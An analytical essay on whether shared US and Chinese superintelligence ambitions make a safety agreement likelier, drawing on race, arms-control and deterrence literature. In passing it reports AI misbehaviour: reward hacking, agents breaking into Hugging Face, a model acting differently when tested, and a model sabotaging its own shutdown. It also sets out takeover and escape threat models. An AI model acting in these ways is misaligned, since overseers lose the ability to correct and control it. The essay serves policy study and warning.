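# Shared superintelligence ambitions and the prospects for US–China agreement on AI safety

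## What the question asks and who the parties are

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but leading AI companies in the United States and China say they are trying to. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think success could be catastrophic for everyone, including whoever builds it first. The two countries are also rivals in trade, technology and military power. By September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

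The United States and China both seem to want superintelligence, a dangerous technology, and it is unclear whether this gives them more reason to talk or to race. If both believe that superintelligence is achievable and that its makers might lose control of it, each has a stake in how carefully the other works, since an accident in Hangzhou could affect California, and vice versa. But each also has a reason to speed up if both believe that whoever succeeds first could dominate everyone else, and that reason gets stronger the more seriously each takes the other's effort. Both arguments assume that superintelligence is possible, and a single official can easily accept both.

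### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. People often describe it as the step before superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and has more than 71,000 signatures, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

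A government could want AGI without wanting superintelligence, but it might not be able to stop at AGI. An AGI could do AI research, and its improvements would make the next system better at that research. The loop could extend to designing and making chips. If this "intelligence explosion" happens, governments racing to build AGI would also be racing to superintelligence, even if they do not intend to. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow progress. If they are right, a common interest in AGI is only weak evidence of a common interest in superintelligence.

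Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report's experts think this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, cites the same report as saying that regaining control might be very expensive or impossible. Loss of control could happen without malice, because developers train AI systems by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of rule-breaking for reward in existing systems, and cite the July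 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Rendall and colleagues count three risks in a race to superintelligence: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. Losing the race harms only the loser, and the other side hopes for it. War and loss of control harm both sides. Asking whether Washington and Beijing see a danger in superintelligence is therefore not enough, because a government that fears only its rival's victory also sees a danger, and that fear gives it a reason to go faster. The risk recognition that matters for agreement is a party's belief (or its acting as if it believes) that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would harm that party too.

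In American official texts, "Super Intelligence", or SI, now means AI in general, not superintelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term throughout the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That would include a program that recommends films. An American official's promise to lead the world in SI is therefore not evidence of wanting superintelligence. The meaning may still change, because the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*,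 2026). Federal agencies meanwhile use both terms, sometimes on the same web page. The same US–China dialogue is an "SI Dialogue" in the White House text that appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and an "AI Dialogue" in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

### Companies, scientists and governments

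"The United States" and "China" are shorthand for many people who want different things. The stated ambition to build superintelligence comes mostly from companies. Some of the people who hold it are also frightened by it. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Companies can also make promises about their own conduct. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate "SI accord" on the day of Trump's renaming order. That accord is not US policy, so China can't hold Washington to it.

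A company's ambition becomes a state's policy when the government adopts it, for example by paying for it or ordering it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This is good evidence of the commission's views, but advice alone does not make state policy. Governments also change their minds. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Biden administration treated AI as a race that a country could lead without necessarily winning, while the Trump administration thinks it can and should win. Chinese leaders, in Werbach's reading, are closer to the Biden view and treat AI as a means to other ends. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government would sign, whether they favour or oppose an agreement, because a government may say one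 thing in public and do another in private. In September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the two governments were discussing safeguards while Trump publicly rejected them.

Scientists have the least power to commit anyone to action, but they have been the most explicit about the danger. In 2023, many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese and Western scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks held in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere. Diplomats call unofficial talks like these, between scientists, scholars and former officials, Track II, and official talks between governments Track I. People in Track II meetings can speak more freely because nobody there can bind a state.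 For the same reason, a strong joint statement is evidence that experts in both countries recognise a risk, but not that either government does.

### From a shared ambition to an agreement that holds

The hopeful inference from a common goal to a working agreement runs through six claims:

1. Both countries are pursuing superintelligence.
2. Both therefore think that it is possible.
3. Both see that it could cause a catastrophe that would harm them too.
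4. Both would rather accept mutual limits than race.
5. They agree on such limits.
6. The agreement holds.

The word "both" tends to refer to different groups as the list goes on. The best evidence for the first claim concerns companies, the best evidence for the third concerns scientists, and the fifth is about governments. Someone who reads the list quickly can think that the same pair of actors wants superintelligence, fears it and is ready to sign an agreement, when each of these describes a different group.

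Pursuing superintelligence, believing it is possible and worrying about losing control of it do not always go together. A company can announce that it is building superintelligence to attract money and staff, whether or not it thinks this is possible, and a ministry can fund a laboratory as a hedge against something it considers unlikely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete evidence of it. Someone who believes it is possible may still think it will be easy to control, or may fear only that the other side will build it first.

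People who fear losing control of AI can see that risk as a reason either to accept limits or to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety when it mattered.

Two governments may both want limits and still never agree on any. Werbach points out that many of the abilities that make advanced AI frightening are also useful to armies and intelligence services, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack or persuading people to become spies. He doubts that either country will give up these abilities itself. If the two do sign an agreement, one may cheat or appear to cheat, or a third party may go ahead regardless. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build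 superintelligence on widely available hardware, at which point an agreement between two governments would cover only part of the problem.

A conclusion that depends on many plausible steps can still be unlikely. As an illustration, if we assume the first claim is true and each of the other five has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%.

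But this is only the chance of reaching an agreement by this route, and there are others. China doesn't need to want superintelligence to worry that an American company will build one and lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, and that holds even for a state with no superintelligence project. If Beijing turned out to have no ambition to build superintelligence, the first premise of the inference from shared ambition would be false, and the lack of ambition might improve the prospects for an agreement.

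### What the Americans and the Soviets managed

The United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons for four decades and still made agreements about them. Werbach lists three interests they found they shared: preventing accidental nuclear escalation, restraining the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and limiting chemical and biological weapons. In this account, cooperation was possible because the two sides agreed about particular scenarios. Both thought that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating, and they could act on that without trusting each other in general or giving up their arsenals. The United States even shared information with the Soviets about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, since preventing a rogue Soviet officer from firing a missile would protect Americans too.

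The Baruch Plan of 1946 was more ambitious. It would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority, but it failed and the arms race went ahead. "Mutual limits", in the fourth claim above, can therefore mean either precautions against specific dangers while both sides keep building, or limits on the building itself. The Cold War record on precautions is fairly encouraging, but the two superpowers accepted limits on building late and in part.

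US–Soviet arms control is an imperfect comparison. American and Soviet negotiators knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but no one has yet observed a superintelligence. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles and aircraft are to count, so it is harder for each side to know what the other has or to check whether it has kept its promises.

### Four answers

People who have thought about whether the common goal makes agreement likelier have come to four different conclusions.

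- The shared aim helps, because a race endangers even its winner and so gives every leading country a reason to avoid one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).
- It hinders, because the prize may be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, and two rivals can't both have that.
- It is not really shared, because the story that China is racing to superintelligence is, in the judgement of the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".
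- It matters little, because each state will act on its own interests whatever its companies hope to build, and those interests could even favour a moratorium, the possibility that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) raises.

People who think the shared aim helps and people who think it hinders can both accept the first three claims in the chain. They disagree about the fourth, which concerns how large the prize looks compared with the danger. Whether the aim is shared at all is a more ordinary factual question, and the discovery of a large Chinese state programme, for example, would largely settle it. The appeal to self-interest is harder to test, because a state's view of its interests depends on what it believes about superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will see little to gain from a moratorium on it.

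## The case that a shared goal makes agreement more likely

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks in the 1980s underlies today's AI, said in an interview in Shanghai in July 2025 that "people cooperate when interests are aligned." He thought that countries' interests diverge on many things, but that no country wants AI to take over. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he expected any country that found a way to prevent a takeover to share it gladly.

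### A danger that crosses borders

A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would not stay in the country where they built it. Rendall and colleagues think it could easily spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do now, or talk people into leaving it switched on. It could do great harm without hating anyone, just by using up resources that people need, its developers included.

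A government that takes superintelligence seriously has to worry about its rival's attempt as well as its own, so it can't make itself safe just by being careful at home. It could try to stop the rival with threats or sabotage, but that is risky against a nuclear power. It could also offer to accept limits if the rival accepts them too. Both governments gain from that deal if each would prefer that neither country built superintelligence than that both tried.

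China has reason to fear an American accident even if it has no superintelligence project, but having one gives it something to trade. A country without a project can ask its rival to stop, but it has to offer something other than stopping in return. When both countries have projects, each can offer to give up the one the other fears.

Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, gives the popular version of this argument in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), where he writes that the winner of an uncontrolled race "might not be China or America, but the AI systems themselves". Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" might make cooperation possible even where formal regulation is not.

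### Whether winning is worth it

A government could accept that both countries share the danger and still race, if it thought winning was worth the risk. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't. Most of their argument is about AGI, but they mean it to cover any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, which would include superintelligence.

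They begin by granting what people who want to race usually believe. AGI is feasible soon, whoever alone controls it will have a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. Even then, they argue, racing makes catastrophe more likely, and they describe five kinds:

- AGI with the wrong goals could take over.
- A person or group in control of an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else.
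- A country that was falling behind could start a war to stop the leader.
- Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole collapsed.
- People could gradually hand power to AI systems that do what they are told, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors.

Researchers could prevent the takeover by solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend. The other four dangers would remain, and dealing with them takes laws, negotiations and public debate. These are slow, and a race leaves less time for them.

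A race would also make alignment research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is less capable than the most capable AI it knows how to handle. Tests can show the developer that it is about to exceed that limit, but this helps only if it can then stop, which is hard to do in a race. And if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety work, before the next generation replaces it.

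Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rival. The winner might need a large lead. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep because the country behind can steal the leader's models, train its own models on their outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before the rival could do any of this, but it would also make the AI harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. For example, AI might help the leader improve its security, which would make theft harder.

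They argue that cooperation could provide most of the benefits expected from racing. A government's main reason to race is to stop its rival from dominating it, and an agreement that neither side will build AGI would also prevent that. The two countries could also agree on something weaker, such as compulsory safety tests, or work together on preventing misuse. A halt would delay any cures and economic growth that AGI might bring.

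They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. But they do not estimate how likely cooperation is, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same. This is a good reason not to start, but it is less useful to a government that thinks its rival has probably started already, because a government does not need certainty to decide that holding back is too dangerous.

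### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks. Being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war are familiar from past arms races, but losing control of humanity's future to agents far more intelligent than people is new.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Americans who want to race because they fear Chinese domination therefore risk bringing it about.

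A race could lead to war in several ways. As crises sped up, a government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. A hidden cyberattack could leave a country weaker than it realised, so that both sides entered a war expecting to win. AI might also learn to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to strike back after an attack. Even if it never did, the fear that it had could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

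A race makes loss of control more likely because it takes time, money and people away from safety research and encourages secrecy. Rendall and colleagues also point to the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors could each do something dangerous alone, the least cautious of them decides what happens to everyone, so one careless country could undo the efforts of the rest.

Some writers are less sure than others that fear of superintelligence would lead to a preventive war. As long as policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. That could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A government that came to believe in superintelligence would have more reason to want an agreement, and more reason to attack if it couldn't get one.

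### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge people who already want to race. They examine what follows if those people are right that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

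If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might try to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and all of them weaken the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing to build it, and the United States has no need to race either.
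- The United States might keep its project secret. But its energy use, buildings and supply chains would probably give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare lead to spend on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped it would.

The argument about loss of control is probably the best part of the paper. A superintelligence could give its builder a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement also makes an AI harder to control, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. An AI that could defeat every army in the world would also be among the most dangerous things to lose control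 of. Trying to build a superintelligence is therefore more dangerous the more decisive the advantage it would give.

Some argue that even a superintelligence under control could end democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it would be far more powerful than their fellow citizens and could stage a coup. This is a good reason for Americans to worry, but it may do little to bring about an agreement. The officials who decide whether to race might expect to be among those few, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to protect.

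The atomic bomb shows how quickly the winner of a race can lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. The arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been.

This kind of argument persuades only people who share its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to give a large but not decisive advantage can ignore it and still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they think a country can compete in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. But an intelligence explosion would make that distinction hard to maintain.

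### Understanding each other's warnings

A common goal might also help the two countries understand each other. Engineers trying to build the most advanced AI use similar methods in both countries and run into similar failures. If an American company warned that one of its models had behaved better because it noticed it was being tested, Chinese engineers would know what this meant. They could look for the same behaviour in their own models and tell their government whether to take the warning seriously. A country that wasn't building advanced AI might have nobody who could do this. The shared vocabulary would also help in negotiations, when the two sides had to define a dangerous capability or a serious incident.

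This is plausible, but the shared vocabulary comes more from using the same methods than from having the same goal. A Chinese company that only wanted to sell better chatbots would train similar models and see many of the same failures.

Governments also don't automatically adopt engineers' vocabulary. The split between "SI" and "AI" in the two governments' texts extends to the channel they announced in September 2026 for warning each other. The channel is for "SI incidents" in the White House's version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese State Council's, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If the United States later gave SI a narrower legal meaning, the two texts could cover different incidents.

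A government can also understand a rival's warning but distrust it, since the rival might exaggerate a danger to slow that government's progress. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development for safety reasons. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

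### Who has to stop

Amodei's essay warned about the dangers of AI and said that pacing its development around the world would require cooperation with China. It also said that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by continuing to restrict Chinese purchases of advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this a "Cold War playbook". Someone in Beijing could agree with everything Amodei said about the dangers and still reject a slowdown that would keep China behind.

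Hausenloy's proposed deal has a similar problem. Nobody would build superintelligence, but Washington could, if necessary, threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rules. Hausenloy thinks the threat may not be necessary, because many leading Chinese academics are also worried. Still, China may see a deal that Washington can enforce against it as more of an ultimatum than an agreement.

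Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that although the United States and China both want to avoid extinction, their interests diverge over who gains more and who ends up with more power. They advise Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI threatened their rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Washington would find it hard to give that reassurance while also trying to hold back China's AI industry.

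*Against racing to AGI* responds to the worry about one-sided restraint by proposing limits that bind both countries, backed by checks and penalties. Katzke and Futerman add that checks that are far from perfect could be enough, because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. This may explain how two countries could keep an agreement, but they would still have to choose one. If both countries froze AI development today, whichever was ahead would stay ahead. If they agreed on a ceiling that neither had reached, the one behind could catch up. The leader and the follower would therefore prefer different agreements, even though either one would limit both countries.

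Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with safety research, which doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. A country that learned how to keep advanced AI under control could share its methods, and the two countries could do research together. Other countries would probably adopt methods that worked, so even one country acting alone could make everyone safer.

### A government that trusts itself

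A government may also think that it can control a superintelligence, whether or not its rival could. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead. It considers being dominated by China as bad as China losing control. A government that cares only about survival will then go ahead, because it faces a 10% chance of disaster if it builds and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

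An agreement could give the United States reason not to build superintelligence by making China less likely to build it. If an agreement cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back. The danger of war could also favor holding back. If building superintelligence also had a 15% chance of starting an equally disastrous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 24%.

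Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer that neither builds superintelligence, as long as there is a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval. But this preference isn't enough to make a government hold back. In their example, the risk of building also has to be greater than the risk that the rival will build anyway. An agreement therefore has to be more reliable when a government is more confident that it can keep control. A government that was 99% sure of keeping control, and wasn't worried about war, would have to be more than 99% sure that its rival would hold back.

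Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would reply that no government should be so confident, because nobody can determine how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. They may be right, but governments will act on their own beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves this problem for later work, since its model treats the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as a fact rather than as each country's own judgment.

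Overconfidence also makes it harder to share safety methods. Although no state has an interest in its rival losing control, if the United States thinks an obedient Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as an escaped one, as it does in Katzke and Futerman's example, it gains nothing by helping China keep control. The United States faced an easier choice when it told the Soviets about permissive action links, because they already had the missiles. Whether a government has more reason to share its alignment methods or keep them secret depends on whether it fears a runaway superintelligence more than its rival's obedient one.

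## The case that a shared goal makes agreement less likely

A government that believes AI could escape human control probably also believes that AI could win wars. Leopold Aschenbrenner therefore expected the same evidence to frighten Washington and Beijing and to make them race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays of June 2024, he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that by the time both governments took the danger seriously enough to sign one, they would also realise that a country that fell months behind might never catch up.

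The argument that a shared belief in superintelligence makes agreement harder doesn't depend on either government being reckless. A government that sees AI as a useful industrial technology would expect to lose some economic growth by accepting a limit, while one that expects superintelligence would fear that its country could lose its independence if the rival cheats.

### What being first might be worth

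The idea of a decisive advantage comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a technology sufficient for "complete world domination". A Lowy Institute essay quotes this definition, and its author found Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand after learning the term.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue many adversaries, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked their power and water systems, but nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear its rivals' nuclear weapons and could do what it liked to those rivals.

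Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thought that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as great an advantage as the coalition had, and in a very fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

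But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weaker evidence of what would happen to China. Aschenbrenner also has to assume that superintelligence could find or disable a rival's nuclear forces, for example with swarms of mouse-sized drones, which is a much more speculative advantage than better tanks.

### Why a treaty might not hold

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated large cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one had cheated by building more, the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else.

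Aschenbrenner thinks limits on AI would be as fragile as total nuclear disarmament, at least in a close race around the time of the first superintelligence. If a lead of months is decisive, a country that broke the agreement could win before the other caught up. Each side would be tempted to try this "breakout" and would worry that the other was about to.

His alternative is for the United States to win first and negotiate afterwards. With a lead of about two years, it could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

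China would have little reason to trust that promise, because nobody could hold the United States to it once it could impose its will on everyone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Chinese leaders who saw an American victory coming might prefer to prevent it while they still could. Aschenbrenner saw this danger too, and predicted "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

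Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* later compared the essays' forecasts with events and found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Washington had made commercial deals and loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. This suggests that American officials did not yet believe a few months could decide everything, whatever they said in public.

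### Precautions that look like threats

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both can end up less secure even if neither wanted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute such competition to the lack of a higher authority that could protect states, rather than to a desire to dominate.

AI makes it especially hard to tell defence from attack. A data centre that runs chatbots could also train a much more dangerous system, and an AI that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's. Even measures that make AI safer can alarm the other side. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to lock down their research so that China can't steal it, but this would also make it harder for China to tell how close the Americans were to superintelligence. *A Costly Illusion of Control*,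 a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that such uncertainty could tempt either country to attack the other's data centres first.

The dilemma gets worse when both countries believe in superintelligence, because each is then more likely to see the other's huge data centres as a bid for dominance rather than a commercial investment. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Brakel (2024) wrote that China and Russia would probably take military action rather than let the United States gain a decisive advantage.

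Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and the Cairo Review essay suggests that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI. But AI would only be an additional motive. As the Lowy Institute essay points out, Beijing had wanted Taiwan for about seven decades before people were talking about AI.

### What American officials and strategists say

By 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was making a blunter version of Aschenbrenner's argument. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site Guancha reported that he ranked this above worries about safety or jobs (*美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, 2026). He also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In September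 he added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

If Bessent is right about why China wants to talk, an agreement that let China catch up would remove China's reason to keep it. Yet he doesn't reject all cooperation. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) recounts that in November he described a US–China dialogue on testing models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down. Someone who thinks being first matters most can still accept measures that don't affect who wins the race.

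Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying, about military AI, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was not discussing superintelligence, but he recognised a danger in AI and accepted it for the sake of speed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason the same way about superintelligence. During the Cold War, some people said "Better dead than Red", and in an AI race officials might similarly accept a chance of losing control of 10% or more if the alternative was to fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

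The most detailed recent argument comes from the strategists Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. They want the United States to deny China chips and other inputs and to develop AI as fast as it can.

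Dodge and Hochberg's argument applies to any technology that makes states more powerful, not just superintelligence, if inspectors can't tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. For example, an AI model that drafts legal briefs can also write phishing emails. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this point, according to a note at the end of the article. The same section describes tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg therefore see a danger in AI besides a Chinese victory, but they still oppose an agreement.

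Those who argue that China would cheat may be right, but their evidence for its intentions is weak. A country that is behind has a reason to want the leader to slow down, whether or not it plans to cheat. If China's interest in a treaty counts as a sign of bad faith, it is hard to see what it could propose that would count as good faith.

### What companies gain from a rival

A company that wants something from its own government can cite a rival's declared ambition. If Chinese companies say they are building superintelligence, an American company can argue that it needs more power stations, the right to train on copyrighted text, or fewer safety rules, because China won't wait. Chinese companies could use American announcements in the same way.

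Lawfare reports that people in Congress and the private sector frequently cite the race with China as a reason to regulate American AI companies lightly. The race also helps people who want more electricity for AI. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, says the United States needs another 92 gigawatts, roughly the output of 60 nuclear power stations. According to Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad*, the most common reason people give for rushing like this is the need to beat China to a decisive threshold.

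Anthropic has used the race to argue for trade restrictions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese lead as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. Keeping chips from China also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

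Officials learn much of what they know about AI from companies, which have more reason to tell them about a rival's progress than about its interest in a deal. What companies say can still be true even when they profit from it. People's views can also change along with their roles. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, according to The Cairo Review essay, he was a staunch proponent of winning that race.

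Companies don't always stress the race, however. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving. Lobbying may have helped convince officials that America must beat China, but by then the belief no longer depended on what the companies wanted.

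Amodei had not abandoned the race either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) puts coordination with authoritarian governments last in a three-step plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, but that greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two. Unless the American lead is that long, his plan can't provide enough time without China's help.

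### A standoff instead of an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. They do not expect a voluntary halt because, like Werbach, they doubt that states will give up abilities their armies want, and they add that neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They do not expect an American victory either, and they object to an American superintelligence project for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman, which is that China would notice it and try to stop it.

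Suppose the United States started an all-out project to build superintelligence. China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of it, so it would want to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the building or threaten other targets. If the Americans expected all this, they would have little reason to start. The threat of American sabotage would restrain China in the same way.

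Sabotaging a superintelligence project would be easier than defending one. Burying a huge data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the standoff already exists and states only need to recognise it.

The threat works only if each country notices a bid for dominance in time. A dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, but the companies could improve their security, as Aschenbrenner wants them to. Late detection could also leave a country far behind. If automated research ran ten times as fast as research does now, a project hidden for a month would make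 ten months of progress at today's pace.

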